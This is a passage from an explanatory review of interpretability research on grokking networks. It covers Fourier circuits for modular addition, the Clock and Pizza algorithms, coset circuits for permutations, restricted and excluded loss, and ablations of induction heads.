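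Nanda and colleagues started with the embedding, a table with 113 rows, one for each number, and 128 columns. They used Fourier analysis to rewrite each column as a sum of waves, then plotted the total strength of each frequency across all the columns. Only six of the 56 frequencies stood out, whereas a table of arbitrary codes would have spread its strength over all of them. Five of the six also appeared in later parts of the network. The rest of the network made no significant use of the sixth, so a frequency can stand out in such a plot even if the network barely uses it.

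Nanda and colleagues also drew heatmaps with one square for each pair of inputs a and b, coloured by a head's attention to a or by a neuron's activity. One head's attention repeated at frequency 35 and one neuron's activity at frequency 42, and the other heads and neurons they plotted showed similar patterns. They call this periodicity "suggestive evidence". It shows that the network works with waves but doesn't show how it uses them.

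To find out, they looked at the weights that lead from the MLP to the scores. These weights read the MLP's activity almost entirely along ten directions, a cosine and a sine for each key frequency, and everything else in them amounts to less than 0.55% of their size. For the cosine direction at frequency 14, the MLP's activity was roughly

44.6 cos(wa) cos(wb) − 43.6 sin(wa) sin(wb)

The identity for cos(w(a + b)) requires two coefficients of equal size and opposite sign, and the network's coefficients are within about 2% of that. A single term in a + b accounts for 93 to 98% of the variance along each of the ten directions. This is much more specific evidence than a spectrum or a heatmap, because a network could be periodic in both inputs without its coefficients matching the identity.

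Nanda and colleagues found that five cosines in a + b − c explain 95% of the variance in the scores. The cosines are unsurprising, because in any network that adds perfectly and treats all sums alike, the score of c depends only on a + b − c, and every such function can be written as a sum of waves in a + b − c using Fourier analysis. It is more informative that five frequencies nearly suffice, since a lookup table that gave one score to right answers and another to wrong ones would use all 56 frequencies equally.

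### Taking the finished network apart

Nanda and colleagues then tested whether the finished network depends on these structures. They wrote its scores as a sum of waves in a and b, deleted some of the waves and measured the loss again. Deleting any one of the key frequencies raised the loss considerably, while deleting any other frequency did not raise it. When they deleted everything except the key frequencies, the loss fell by 70%, to 7.2 × 10⁻⁸.

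The network already answered every question correctly, and the 70% drop in loss was less than a millionth of a nat, but it does show that the other frequencies contributed only noise. The opposite test, removing the ten output directions from the MLP's activity, showed that the network depends on them. The loss rose from almost zero to 5.27, which is worse than the 4.73 (the natural logarithm of 113) that a network would get by giving all 113 answers the same probability. Keeping only those ten directions halved the original loss.

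They ran similar tests on the neurons. A formula with products of at most two sines and cosines, all at a single frequency, fitted 433 of the 512 neurons well. Replacing the activity of all 433 with their formulas raised the loss by only 3%. Keeping only the parts of each formula that depend on a + b lowered the loss by 77%.

The ablations show that the finished network relies almost entirely on cosines and sines of a + b at five frequencies. They don't show how the network computes these terms, because a formula can match a neuron's activity without revealing the steps that produced it. Nanda and colleagues later used the same deletions to define two measures, restricted and excluded loss, that track the key frequencies during training.

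Four more networks of the same design, trained from different random starting weights, gave similar results, each with three or four key frequencies. One used 2, 9, 19 and 31, so the choice of frequencies is largely arbitrary. Deleting the key frequencies raised their loss to between 6.5 and 11. Nanda and colleagues also varied the depth, the modulus and the amount of data, and concluded that every network that generalised with weight decay used some variant of the algorithm.

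Not every network that generalised had a sparse spectrum. Some networks trained with dropout, which switches off random neurons during training, generalised without weight decay, but their embeddings did not concentrate on a few frequencies. A search only for sparse embeddings would have missed these networks.

### Similar circles, a different algorithm

A strong peak in the embedding spectrum usually means that the numbers lie on a circle when plotted along the right two directions. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) plotted such circles for two networks that add modulo 59. They found that the circles looked alike, although the networks used them differently.

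One network was an ordinary one-layer transformer. In the other, every head attended equally to all positions, whatever the tokens were. Such a head cannot multiply, so the network adds the vectors for a and b before they reach the MLP. Zhong and colleagues concluded that the ordinary transformer used the algorithm Nanda and colleagues had described, and that the network with constant attention used a different one. Zhong and colleagues named the first algorithm the Clock and the second the Pizza.

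The Pizza algorithm takes the midpoint between the positions of a and b, which usually falls inside the circle. On a 12-hour clock face, 2 and 4 add up to 6, and their midpoint lies in the direction of 3. The midpoint of 1 and 5, which also add up to 6, lies in the same direction but nearer the centre. The numbers 8 and 10 add up to 18, which is again 6 on the clock, and their midpoint lies towards 9, directly opposite 3. All pairs that sum to 6 therefore have midpoints on the line through 3 and 9, and every other sum has its own line. The network only has to identify which line the midpoint is on, or which pair of opposite pizza slices contains it, to find the answer. This requires absolute values instead of products, and ReLU neurons can easily compute absolute values.

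The two algorithms give slightly different scores at each frequency:

Clock: score of c = cos(w(a + b − c))

Pizza: score of c = |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

The additional factor is the distance from the centre to the midpoint. It is zero when a and b are exactly opposite each other. On a clock face, the midpoint of 1 and 7 and the midpoint of 2 and 8 are both the centre, so the algorithm cannot distinguish 1 + 7 = 8 from 2 + 8 = 10. No two numbers are exactly opposite when the modulus is odd, but nearly opposite pairs cause almost the same difficulty. The network compensates by using several circles, so that pairs that are nearly opposite on one are closer together on another.

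Zhong and colleagues used two tests to tell the algorithms apart:

- **Gradient symmetry** compares the effect of a small change in the vector for a with the effect of the same change in the vector for b. In the Pizza algorithm, the two effects are identical because the network averages the vectors first. In the Clock algorithm, they generally differ. The similarity was 99% in the network with constant attention and 33% in the ordinary one.
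- **Distance irrelevance** measures how much the score of the right answer varies among pairs with the same difference a − b, relative to how much it varies among all pairs. A low value means that the difference matters, as the Pizza formula predicts. The values were 0.17 for constant attention and 0.85 for the ordinary transformer.

Constant attention nearly guarantees symmetric gradients, so the high similarity is weak evidence of what that network learned. Distance irrelevance is more informative because the architecture doesn't require a sum to be harder when the two numbers are far apart on a circle. Zhong and colleagues also treat distance irrelevance as the decisive test for Pizza. When they kept only one circle of the embedding, the Pizza formula explained 99% of the variance in the scores, compared with 75% for the Clock formula.

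These formulas also help test whether the network that Nanda and colleagues analyzed used the Pizza algorithm. If its scores had contained the Pizza factor at every frequency, plain cosines in a + b − c could have explained at most 8/π², or about 81%, of their variance. They explained 95%, so that network was not a pure Pizza. Some of the other networks that Nanda and colleagues examined are harder to classify. Plain cosines explained 64% of the variance in one trained on 80% of all pairs, and between 71 and 74% in three trained with light dropout. These fits are too weak to single out the Clock, but they don't prove that the networks use the Pizza algorithm, since a frequency missing from the list of key frequencies would also lower the percentage.

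Circles can also be present without contributing much to the answer. The Pizza network's embedding contained three main circles and three companions that seemed to compensate for nearly opposite pairs on the main circles. The main circles alone gave 99.7% accuracy, while the companions alone gave only 16.7%. Zhong and colleagues suggest that the companions were useful earlier in training and lost most of their role as weight decay pruned the network, but did not test this on checkpoints.

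Zhong and colleagues trained many networks with different mixes of ordinary and constant attention to see when each algorithm appears. Networks with mostly constant attention learned Pizza and those with mostly ordinary attention learned Clock, with a fairly sharp boundary between them. Wider networks needed more ordinary attention to learn Clock. Some networks probably combine the two, using one algorithm on some circles and the other on the rest. *Clustering and Alignment* (2024), a study of how networks learn modular addition, also found the Pizza algorithm, so it is not unique to one set of experiments.

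Only 34% of the one-layer transformers that reached perfect accuracy on unseen pairs met Zhong and colleagues' strict criterion for a circular embedding, compared with 6 to 12% of those with two to four layers. Some of the rejected networks may have had imperfect circles, but in others the numbers lay along a line or a more complicated curve. A network can therefore do modular addition without a circular embedding, and finding one is not enough to identify the algorithm.

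### Combining permutations

A similar disagreement arose over the harder task of combining permutations, or rearrangements, of five items. There are 120 of these permutations. Doing one after another is equivalent to doing a single permutation, so a network can learn the table of combinations just as it learns an addition table. Mathematicians call both systems groups. Unlike in addition, the order usually affects the result.

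Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, proposed one algorithm for every finite group. It uses representations, which assign a matrix to each element so that combining two elements corresponds to multiplying their matrices. The network looks up the matrices for a and b, multiplies them, then multiplies the result by the inverse of the matrix for a candidate c. The score of c is the trace of the final matrix, which is the sum of its diagonal entries. If c is the right answer, the final matrix is the identity, which has the largest trace. For addition modulo 113, the matrices are rotations of a plane and the trace is 2 cos(w(a + b − c)), so the Fourier algorithm is a special case.

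Chughtai and colleagues trained a network without attention to combine permutations of five items and found that traces from just two representations explained 84.8% of the variance in its scores. The sign representation records whether a permutation consists of an even or odd number of swaps, and the standard representation uses four-by-four matrices. Replacing the network's scores with an approximation built from these traces reduced the loss by 70%. The embedding occupied only 17 of 120 possible dimensions. They also found the matrix for the combined permutation encoded in the MLP's activity.

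In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) repeated the same experiment and reached a different conclusion. They looked at what each neuron received from each of the two permutations separately, before the ReLU. Almost every neuron received only a few distinct values, and these matched cosets, which are sets of permutations that share a feature. For example, all permutations that move the item in place 5 to place 1 form a coset.

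This allows the network to combine permutations without multiplying matrices. Suppose a neuron checks whether the combined permutation moves an item from place 5 to place 1. The first permutation moves the item from place 5 to some intermediate place, and the second moves an item from some place to place 1. The item reaches place 1 only if those two places are the same. The neuron assigns the numbers 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4 to the five places for the second permutation, and the same numbers with opposite signs for the first. If both permutations involve place 2, the inputs are −2 and 2, which cancel. If the second involves place 4 instead, the inputs are −2 and −2, and the sum of −4 shows that the item ends up elsewhere. ReLU would turn this −4 into zero, the same output as a match, so the network needs another neuron with the signs reversed to detect such cases. With 25 such checks, one for each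 pair of places, the network can identify every permutation of five items.

Much of the evidence for the matrix account fits the coset account equally well. The trace of the standard representation is the number of items a permutation leaves in place, minus one. The matrix algorithm therefore scores a candidate by the number of items that it and the correct permutation send to the same place. If the 25 coset checks were perfect on-off switches, adding their outputs would give the same score, apart from a constant. The embedding does not distinguish the two accounts either. Once their averages are removed, the 25 yes-or-no functions of the form "moves the item in place i to place j" span the same 16 dimensions as the standard representation. The permutation's sign accounts for the embedding's seventeenth dimension.

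The two accounts disagree about the step in between, where the network combines its inputs. Stander and colleagues have stronger evidence about this step. Their coset account explains why neurons receive only a few distinct values, which the matrix multiplication account gives no reason to expect, and they also ran causal experiments on the proposed circuit. They are still cautious, and stress how difficult it was to be confident about a mechanism even in a setting this simple.

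This dispute affects how to read training plots. Chughtai and colleagues plotted how closely the network's scores matched each representation, and saw the sign representation appear around epoch 250 and the standard one around epoch 50,000. If Stander and colleagues are right, these curves actually follow the growth of parity checks and place checks, so the dates would still be correct but the plot would be labeled with the wrong mechanism.

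Chughtai and colleagues also found that runs varied in which representations the network used, how many it used and the order in which it learned them. They concluded that networks share general principles but not exact circuits, and that studying a single network is therefore not enough. The dispute about the mechanism does not undermine that conclusion.

### One template for both kinds of group

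McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) argue in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* that Clock, Pizza and the coset circuits are versions of one strategy. They start from the Chinese remainder theorem, a result about recovering a number from its remainders. For example, a number below 91 that leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 could be 3, 10, 17 and so on. If it also leaves a remainder of 10 when divided by 13, it can only be 10. Each remainder picks out a coset, and 10 is the only number in both cosets.

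The theorem requires a modulus with suitable factors, which 113 lacks because it is prime. McCracken and colleagues therefore introduce approximate cosets, sets of numbers that lie close together on one of the network's circles. At frequency 14, the nearest neighbours of 17 are 9 and 25, followed by 1 and 33. At frequency 35, they are 59 and 88. A neuron tuned to one frequency can only narrow the answer to such a neighbourhood, but the neighbourhoods differ between frequencies, and the right answer belongs to all of them.

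This proposal makes predictions as well as redescribing the earlier results. McCracken and colleagues prove that a number of random frequencies proportional to the logarithm of the modulus is enough to separate right from wrong answers. By their formula, four random frequencies for a modulus of 113 have at least an even chance of keeping every wrong answer's score more than 0.4 below the right answer's, on a scale where each frequency contributes at most 1. That fits the three to five frequencies that Nanda and colleagues found in their main set-up. When McCracken and colleagues varied the modulus, the number of frequencies grew roughly with its logarithm in Clock, Pizza and attention-free networks.

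They also trained networks on addition modulo 66, where exact cosets exist. A wave of frequency 11 takes only six different values there, so a neuron tuned to it can sort numbers by their remainder after division by 6. All the architectures tended to learn frequencies that divide the modulus.

The evidence is strongest for the first layer. Most first-layer neurons in both Clock and Pizza networks respond to the sum of a wave in a and a wave in b, and neurons from the two kinds of network look the same after rescaling to a common frequency. When McCracken and colleagues replaced neurons with fitted waves, accuracy stayed high across many settings. In the later layers of transformers, the fits also needed terms that mix a and b.

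The unification settles less than the title suggests, because the strategy deliberately leaves open how a network carries out each step. Clock and Pizza networks can both follow it, but unlike a Clock network, a Pizza network has trouble with nearly opposite numbers when it loses some of its circles. A researcher who wants to predict such failures still needs the distinction Zhong and colleagues drew between them. Barez and colleagues describe the learned algorithm as trigonometric identities that implement modular addition, which is broad enough to cover both.

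The extension to other groups is still a conjecture. McCracken and colleagues rely on Stander and colleagues' results for the permutation groups and tested none of the groups in between. They also found that a network with one hidden layer and fixed input codes learns all the available frequencies, but that it learns only a few when a layer or a trainable embedding is added, and they do not know why.

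## Restricted and excluded loss over a grokking run

Nanda and colleagues deleted waves from the finished network's scores, then made similar deletions at checkpoints throughout the run and plotted the loss at each one. They propose the two resulting curves, restricted loss and excluded loss, as progress measures for grokking.

### Computing the two measures

For one candidate answer c, the network's scores form a table of 113 rows and 113 columns, with an entry for every pair (a, b). A two-dimensional Fourier transform rewrites this table exactly as a sum of 12,769 terms, each of which multiplies a wave in a by a wave in b. Four of these terms matter at each key frequency:

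cos(wa) cos(wb), sin(wa) sin(wb), sin(wa) cos(wb), cos(wa) sin(wb)

The first two combine into cos(w(a + b)) and the last two into sin(w(a + b)), so the five key frequencies account for 20 terms. The calculation of restricted loss has four steps:

1. Run the checkpoint on all 12,769 pairs, including the training pairs, and record the 113 scores for each.
2. Apply the Fourier transform to the table for each candidate answer.
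3. Keep the constant term and the 20 key-frequency terms, and set the other 12,748 to zero.
4. Convert the remaining terms back into scores and compute the loss.

Excluded loss uses the same transform but removes the key-frequency terms, and it is measured only on the training pairs. A network can get a training pair right either by adding the numbers or by memorising the answer. Nanda and colleagues expected memorised answers to be spread across all the waves, so that removing a few terms would hardly affect them.

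A hypothetical lookup table supports this expectation. On every training pair, it gives the right answer a score of 20 and every other answer a score of zero, so its training loss is 2.3 × 10⁻⁷. Removing the key-frequency terms raises this loss only to about 4 × 10⁻⁷, whereas removing them from a finished network makes it do worse than a uniform guess.

Nanda and colleagues also tracked the sum of the squared weights and the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality. They applied the Gini coefficient to the strengths of the frequencies in the embedding and in the weights from the MLP to the scores. It is 0 if all 56 frequencies are equally strong, and 0.91 if five of them share all the strength equally.

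### Three phases of one run

| | Memorisation (epochs 0 to 1,400) | Circuit formation (1,400 to 9,400) | Cleanup (9,400 to 14,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test loss | high | high and flat | drops suddenly |
| Excluded loss | falls | rises | levels off |
| Restricted loss | high | starts to fall | keeps falling |
| Gini coefficient | nearly flat | rises slowly | rises sharply |

During memorisation, excluded loss falls along with training loss. The network is fitting its training pairs without the frequencies it will eventually use.

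Training loss and test loss both stay flat during the 8,000 epochs of circuit formation. But excluded loss rises, which shows that the network's answers on the training pairs, though already correct, come to depend on the key frequencies. Restricted loss and the sum of squared weights both start to fall. Nanda and colleagues fitted the scores at each checkpoint with the five cosines in a + b − c and found that each cosine's contribution grew smoothly.

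Test loss drops only in the cleanup phase, when the sum of squared weights falls steeply and the embedding and output weights become concentrated in a few frequencies. Four other runs of the same design went through the same phases. All five runs finished memorising at around epoch 1,400, but circuit formation and cleanup came at different times in each, so the end of memorisation can't be used to predict when grokking will occur.

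### Why accuracy jumps during cleanup

Accuracy on unseen pairs jumps long after the addition circuit starts to form because the network's scores are the sum of contributions from the circuit and from the memorised answers. For an unseen pair, the memorised part does not include the right answer, but it still contributes to all 113 scores.

Suppose the circuit gives the right answer a fixed lead over the other 112 answers, and memorisation adds independent noise to each score. If the lead equals one standard deviation of the noise, the right answer scores highest on about 8% of unseen pairs. Halving the noise raises this to 31%, and halving it again raises it to 91%. Accuracy can therefore rise sharply while the circuit stays the same and the noise shrinks steadily. Restricted loss falls earlier because its calculation discards most of this noise.

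The noise disappears because weight decay constantly pushes the network's weights toward zero. Once the circuit can handle the training pairs, the memorised answers no longer lower the loss enough to offset the penalty on the weights that store them. Google PAIR, a research group, demonstrated this on a simpler task in which some input digits are irrelevant. Most weights moved smoothly from the memorising solution to the general one, and the network generalised rapidly when weight decay removed the last weights attached to the irrelevant digits. Training loss rose slightly beforehand because the smaller weights made the network's probabilities a little less accurate.

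### Choosing the frequencies afterwards

Both curves for this run depend on the five frequencies that the trained network uses, which Nanda and colleagues read from its final weights. The frequencies differ from run to run, so nobody could have plotted the curves during training.

The choice also limits what the curves can show about earlier training. If the network relied on some other frequency at epoch 3,000 and later dropped it, restricted loss would leave out its contribution as noise, and excluded loss would include it as memorisation. This concern is realistic because Zhong and colleagues suspected that some circles in their Pizza network had been useful earlier in training.

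Nanda and colleagues also computed excluded loss separately for each of the 56 frequencies and took the highest value at each checkpoint. They report that the curves look broadly similar. This method doesn't require a list of key frequencies, but it still assumes that the network will add using waves, which they knew only from analyzing a finished network.

*Where Grokking Happens* (2026) finalized its protocol and analysis code before anyone computed the Fourier results, so nobody could adjust the analysis to improve them. It compared 12 pairs of runs, each with a main run and a control. The gain it predicted in a restricted measure appeared in all 12 pairs, and the gain in an excluded measure appeared in 11. The analysis took the frequencies from the main run's embedding after the transition and applied them to earlier checkpoints, so the result confirms the pattern but is not a forecast.

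Restricted loss also depends on the list of frequencies being complete. *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (2024) reports that keeping only the key frequencies gives a loss of about 5 × 10⁻⁸ for modular addition, but 0.71 for modular subtraction. The subtraction network used several other frequencies that were not prominent enough to count as key. A curve of its restricted loss would suggest that the network never finished learning the solution.

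Nanda and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot predict when the transition will happen. Their measures change fairly smoothly beforehand, but the researchers have no general notion of a critical value at which test loss must fall. They also describe the measures as specific to small networks on one algorithmic task, and the analysis behind them took a lot of manual work.

### What the filter adds to a checkpoint

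Restricted loss measures the performance of a checkpoint combined with a filter, which can be better than that of the checkpoint alone. The filter keeps only simple combinations of waves at the right frequencies, so part of the solution is built into the measurement.

This problem is more serious because the Fourier transform uses the network's scores on all pairs, including the training pairs. The lookup table described earlier scores 20 for the right answer on training pairs and zero everywhere else. For each possible sum, about 34 of the 113 pairs that produce it are in the training set. A wave in a + b takes the same value on all 113 pairs, so the filter averages over them and applies the result to the 79 unseen pairs too. After filtering, the right answer scores about 0.58 on a typical pair and the best wrong answer about 0.33. The right answer would score highest on nearly every unseen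 pair, although the table contains no information about them.

The loss changes much less than the accuracy. All the filtered scores are small, so restricted loss falls only from 4.73 to about 4.2. The lookup table would need a score of about 190 instead of 20 to bring it down to 1. Leakage from training pairs therefore cannot explain the later fall in restricted loss towards 10⁻⁷. But leakage could considerably inflate restricted accuracy, which Nanda and colleagues also plotted and took as a sign that the network learns to generalise before it removes the noise.

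A real memorising network doesn't give every answer a score of zero on unseen pairs, and its errors there may cancel the leak. Restricted loss stayed high during memorisation in the main run, which suggests the leak was small, although a drop of half a nat would be easy to miss on a curve that ends near 10⁻⁷. Nanda and colleagues specify training data for excluded loss but don't say which pairs they used for restricted loss. Measuring restricted loss on unseen pairs alone would not solve the problem, because the transform already mixes in scores from the training pairs. A cleaner version would fit the waves only to the scores on unseen pairs.

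Excluded loss is better evidence than restricted loss that a checkpoint uses the circuit. It is measured after removing part of the network's outputs, and it rises only if the answers on the training pairs relied on that part. Excluded loss did not rise in a run without weight decay, which never generalised.

### An adder rebuilt from networks that cannot add

*Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* (Swaroop, 2026) does much more than filter the outputs. Its networks have no attention, only one layer of 256 ReLU neurons, and learn addition modulo 97 from 30% of the pairs. After training, the input weights of most neurons form square waves, which switch between one positive and one negative value at a single frequency.

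Each wave has a phase, which is its position on the circle. A typical neuron has one phase for a, one for b and one for its output, and the output phase is the sum of the other two. This makes sense for addition, because a neuron that is active when a is near one point on the circle and b is near another should push the output towards answers near the sum of those points.

Swaroop extracted only one frequency and three phases from each neuron and used them to build a new network. Its input weights were ideal square waves and its output weights were ideal cosines, all with the same amplitude, and it had no biases. A second version kept the amplitudes and biases that the original network had learned. The accuracies below are for unseen pairs, averaged over 15 runs.

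| Original network | Original accuracy | Rebuilt | Rebuilt with learned amplitudes and biases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct labels, training pairs just fitted | 0.00% | 85.2% | 55.2% |
| 30% wrong labels, training pairs just fitted | 0.10% | 67.6% | 46.5% |
| 30% wrong labels, end of training | 0.40% | 95.8% | 95.1% |
| Correct labels, end of training | 99.98% | 99.9% | 99.9% |

The best-known result, a rise in accuracy from 0.40% to 95.8%, comes from networks that were trained on partly wrong labels and never generalised, measured at the end of training. In ordinary networks that had memorised their training pairs but not yet grokked, the comparable rise was from 0.00% to 85.2%. An accuracy of zero is worse than guessing, which would give about 1%. One likely reason is that any training pair with the same number in the same position as an unseen pair has a different answer, so copying the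 answer from a similar pair is always wrong.

The rebuilding itself contributes a lot to the accuracy. Swaroop also built networks from scratch with random phases that obeyed the sum rule, and these reached 98.5% with 256 neurons and no training. The original network therefore only has to supply phases that roughly follow the rule. At the early checkpoint, the weights looked almost random. Swaroop's periodicity score, which compares a neuron's strongest frequency with its average one, was 2.57, and random weights typically score between 2 and 3. No neuron came near 7.5, the threshold for being clearly periodic. The three sets of weights had the same strongest frequency in only 16% of neurons, compared with 95% at the end of training.

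The reconstruction gives each neuron a single frequency, replaces its irregular weights with a perfect wave, and sets all amplitudes equal and all biases to zero. Restoring the learned amplitudes and biases lowers accuracy from 85% to 55%.

Applying the method to random weights produced an accuracy of about 1%, so the method does not account for the whole result, and the early phases must contain information about addition. But the memorising networks, unlike the random weights, had been fitted to nearly a third of the addition table. Their phases may only reflect those training pairs, which the rebuilding then extends to the rest of the table, much as the Fourier filter does with a lookup table.

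Swaroop's experiments support the claim that information about the right phases is present once the network has memorised its training pairs. Swaroop draws the broader conclusion that grokking sharpens an algorithm that is already there. To show that generalisation develops from these phases, researchers would have to disturb them at the early checkpoint, continue training and see whether grokking was delayed.

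Rebuilt accuracy is also a poor predictor of generalisation. It is higher for the finished networks with 30% wrong labels, which never generalised, than for networks with correct labels that had not yet generalised but later did. A low value can also mislead. When Swaroop changed the activation function from ReLU to tanh, the trained networks reached 99.6% accuracy, but their rebuilt versions scored only about 1%. The phases in those networks follow the sum rule only up to a half turn, which the rebuilding doesn't allow for.

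### Measures that need no finished solution

The idea of hidden progress predates this work on modular addition. In *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, Barak and colleagues (2022) trained networks to detect whether an odd number of k particular bits in an n-bit string are ones, without specifying which k bits count. The networks' performance stays flat for a long time and then improves abruptly. Barak and colleagues showed mathematically that the average gradient differs slightly between relevant and irrelevant bits. Training therefore gradually strengthens the solution even while loss and error stay flat, instead of searching at random for the right bits.

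One measure in this tradition, the distance the weights have moved from their starting values, requires no knowledge of the solution. Lin and Wang (2026), in *Mapping the Emergence of Regularization-Driven Dynamics in Grokking*, tested it on a task where a network sees two numbers from 0 to 47 and must say whether both are even or both are odd. The distance stopped growing early in training, thousands of epochs before the network generalised.

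Lin and Wang also adapted restricted loss to this task. Their version avoids the hindsight problem because the correct answers form a checkerboard on a 48 by 48 grid, so the component to keep is known before training begins. In the four runs they examined, restricted loss stayed near chance for almost the whole plateau and began to fall only about 50 epochs before ordinary test loss. Restricted loss therefore does not always give the long warning seen in modular addition, even when the component to keep is known in advance.

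The parity result also shows that leakage from training pairs is not inevitable. The network trained on 267 distinct pairs out of 2,304. A lookup table that gave the right answer a probability of 99% on those pairs and 50% on all the others would have a restricted loss of about 0.46, well below the chance level of 0.69. The network's restricted loss stayed near chance, so its outputs on other pairs must have largely cancelled the contribution of the memorised ones.

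Lin and Wang obtained a much earlier signal by disturbing the run. They raised or lowered weight decay for 500 epochs, restored it, and measured how far this shifted when the network generalised. When they did this early in the plateau, the size of the change was not consistently related to the shift. When they did it later, larger increases brought generalisation forward by more, and larger decreases delayed it by more. This pattern was present about 4,000 epochs before the undisturbed network reached 90% accuracy.

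The method requires no knowledge of the algorithm, but it cannot serve as a warning in practice, because each disturbed copy must train until it generalises before its result is known. For the parity task, Lin and Wang trained 81,190 copies of 30 runs, which they chose from 1,000 candidates. Only 105 of the candidates had a long plateau followed by a single sharp rise, and they could identify these only after the runs had finished.

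Xu (2026), in *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry*, describes what a useful warning would have to do. A network with perfect training accuracy and poor test accuracy may be about to grok, or it may never generalise, and the usual curves look the same in both cases. Several recent papers propose general measures for telling them apart:

- *Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation* (2026) uses spectral entropy, which falls as activity concentrates in fewer directions. In ten runs, its forecasts of the grokking date came within 20% of the true date, on average 12,370 steps ahead. But the critical value was 0.609 for arithmetic modulo 97 and 0.655 for combining permutations, so a new task would first need completed runs to set the threshold. All ten runs grokked, which leaves the rate of false alarms unknown.
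- *Dimensional Criticality at Grokking Across MLPs and Transformers* (2026) reports a measure of dimension that differs between runs that grok and runs that don't, 100 to 200 epochs in advance. The measure passes through a critical value of 1 at grokking, but this crossing is visible only after the researchers line up the runs by their grokking dates. Plotted against ordinary training time, the pooled runs show no clear crossing.
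- *Topological Signatures of Grokking* (2026) measures loops in the embedding, without fixing their frequencies in advance. The largest loop grows from about 0.08 to between 0.29 and 0.35 on the paper's scale, but it does so at the moment of grokking and gives no clear warning.

*Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (2026) makes the most ambitious claim. It reports forecasts for individual runs, with error ranges, a controlled false-alarm rate and a blind test whose criteria were set in advance. Its forecaster uses the size of the weights and the timing of changes in the network's representations. The paper also tested a spectral indicator that needed no labelled data, but it failed when the researchers tried to confirm it. They criticise an earlier proposal of the same kind for not reporting how much warning it gives or how often it raises a false alarm.

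## Removing induction heads from trained models

Researchers test whether a trained language model uses its induction heads by switching them off and measuring how much less the model benefits from context. The results are clear for very small models, but for larger ones they depend on how researchers measure the use of context and on what else the removed heads do.

### Ways to knock out a head

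The simplest method replaces a head's output with zeros. This changes the inputs to later components, so later heads may attend to different places, and the measured damage includes these indirect effects. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that zeroing heads that carried information about the hidden rules behind a sequence made the models' predictions worse and their induction heads attend to the right tokens less often. Zeroing the same number of other heads hurt the predictions much less.

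Replacing a head's output with zeros can also give later layers an unusual input. If a head adds nearly the same vector to every text, later layers will have adapted to it, and removing it can harm the model even if the head passes on no information. Mean ablation avoids this by replacing the head's output with its average over many texts, which keeps the constant part and removes whatever varies between texts.

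A third method, pattern-preserving ablation, runs the model twice. In the first run, researchers record where every head attends. In the second, they zero one head's output and force the other heads to attend where they did before. This measures the head's effect on the prediction, both directly and through the content that later heads copy, but not its effect on where later heads attend. It therefore understates the importance of previous-token heads, whose role in the induction circuit is to guide the induction head's attention. In Olsson and colleagues' attention-only models, induction heads form in the last layer, with no later heads to influence, so zeroing alone and pattern-preserving ablation give the same result for them.

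Removing any head can do some damage, so researchers usually remove an equal number of randomly chosen heads for comparison. *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough* (2025) does this separately in each layer, since heads in some layers may matter more than heads in others, regardless of their function.

### Small models, one head at a time

Olsson and colleagues report 50,000 pattern-preserving ablations, each of which removed a single head from a small model at one checkpoint. In the attention-only models, induction heads accounted for almost all of the in-context learning score (loss at the 50th token minus loss at the 500th) from the start of the phase change to the end of training.

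The attention-only result is easy to interpret because these models are simple. Apart from a final rescaling, the score of each possible next token is the sum of the heads' contributions and a term that depends only on the current token, so any use of earlier text must come from the heads. With the attention patterns frozen, removing a head just subtracts its contributions.

Removing most of the other heads raised the in-context learning score. For example, a model might have a loss of 3.0 at the 50th token and 2.6 at the 500th. Removing a head that helps with ordinary English might raise these losses to 3.4 and 2.8, with a smaller increase at the 500th token because the model can partly compensate by copying from earlier text. The score would then rise from 0.4 to 0.6, although the model had become worse at both positions. When an ablation changes the score, the losses therefore need to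 be checked too.

Olsson and colleagues also compared each ablation with the phase change. They measured how the loss on each of 10,000 tokens changed over the phase change, and how it changed when they removed a head. They scaled the first list of changes to length one and took its dot product with the second. The result was negative for induction heads, so removing them partly undid the phase change. This is more specific evidence than a fall in the score, because it shows that the ablation affects many of the same predictions as the phase change.

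There were two exceptions. In the six-layer attention-only model, removing a head that formed in the second half of training had an effect similar to removing an induction head, although it was not one. In the six-layer model with MLPs, removing one induction head moved the in-context learning score in the opposite direction from removing the others. Olsson and colleagues could not explain either case.

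Ablations are harder to interpret in models with MLPs. Removing a head can shift the input to an MLP neuron enough to disrupt the neuron, even if the head had no meaningful role there. An MLP may also use information from two heads but work reasonably well with either one, so removing one head has little effect. Olsson and colleagues therefore call their ablations only suggestive about whether induction heads are the primary mechanism in these models.

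"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" includes no ablations of the full-scale models. It estimates that the compute needed to remove every head in turn grows with the number of parameters to the power 1.33, so testing a model a thousand times larger takes about 10,000 times as much compute. The paper's overall grades for its evidence reflect the missing ablations. Each entry below gives the strength and type of the paper's best argument.

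| Claim about in-context learning | Small attention-only models | Small models with MLPs | Full-scale models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Induction heads contribute to it | strong, causal | strong, causal | medium, correlational and mechanistic |
| Induction heads account for most of it | strong, causal | medium, causal | medium, correlational |

The grade at the bottom right seems generous, given how widely spaced the checkpoints of the full-scale models are.

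Even a clean ablation removes everything a head does, including behaviour that researchers have not identified. In a comment published with the paper by Olsson and colleagues, Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research reports that he and his colleagues replaced a head's attention with an idealised pattern in two-layer attention-only models, then measured how much of the damage from a full ablation this avoided. For a previous-token head, attending exactly one token back avoided 99% of the damage. For an induction head, a simple version of the induction rule avoided about 65%. Also matching on the previous two tokens added another 10 percentage points, which left about a quarter of the head's contribution unexplained by these rules.

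### About ten heads in Llama-3-8B

In-context learning can also mean few-shot learning, which is working out a task from a few examples in the prompt. Olsson and colleagues found some evidence that induction heads help with this. In their 13-billion-parameter model, one induction head gave about 65% of its attention to the correct earlier labels in a made-up classification task. They did not remove the head to test whether the model's performance on the task depended on it.

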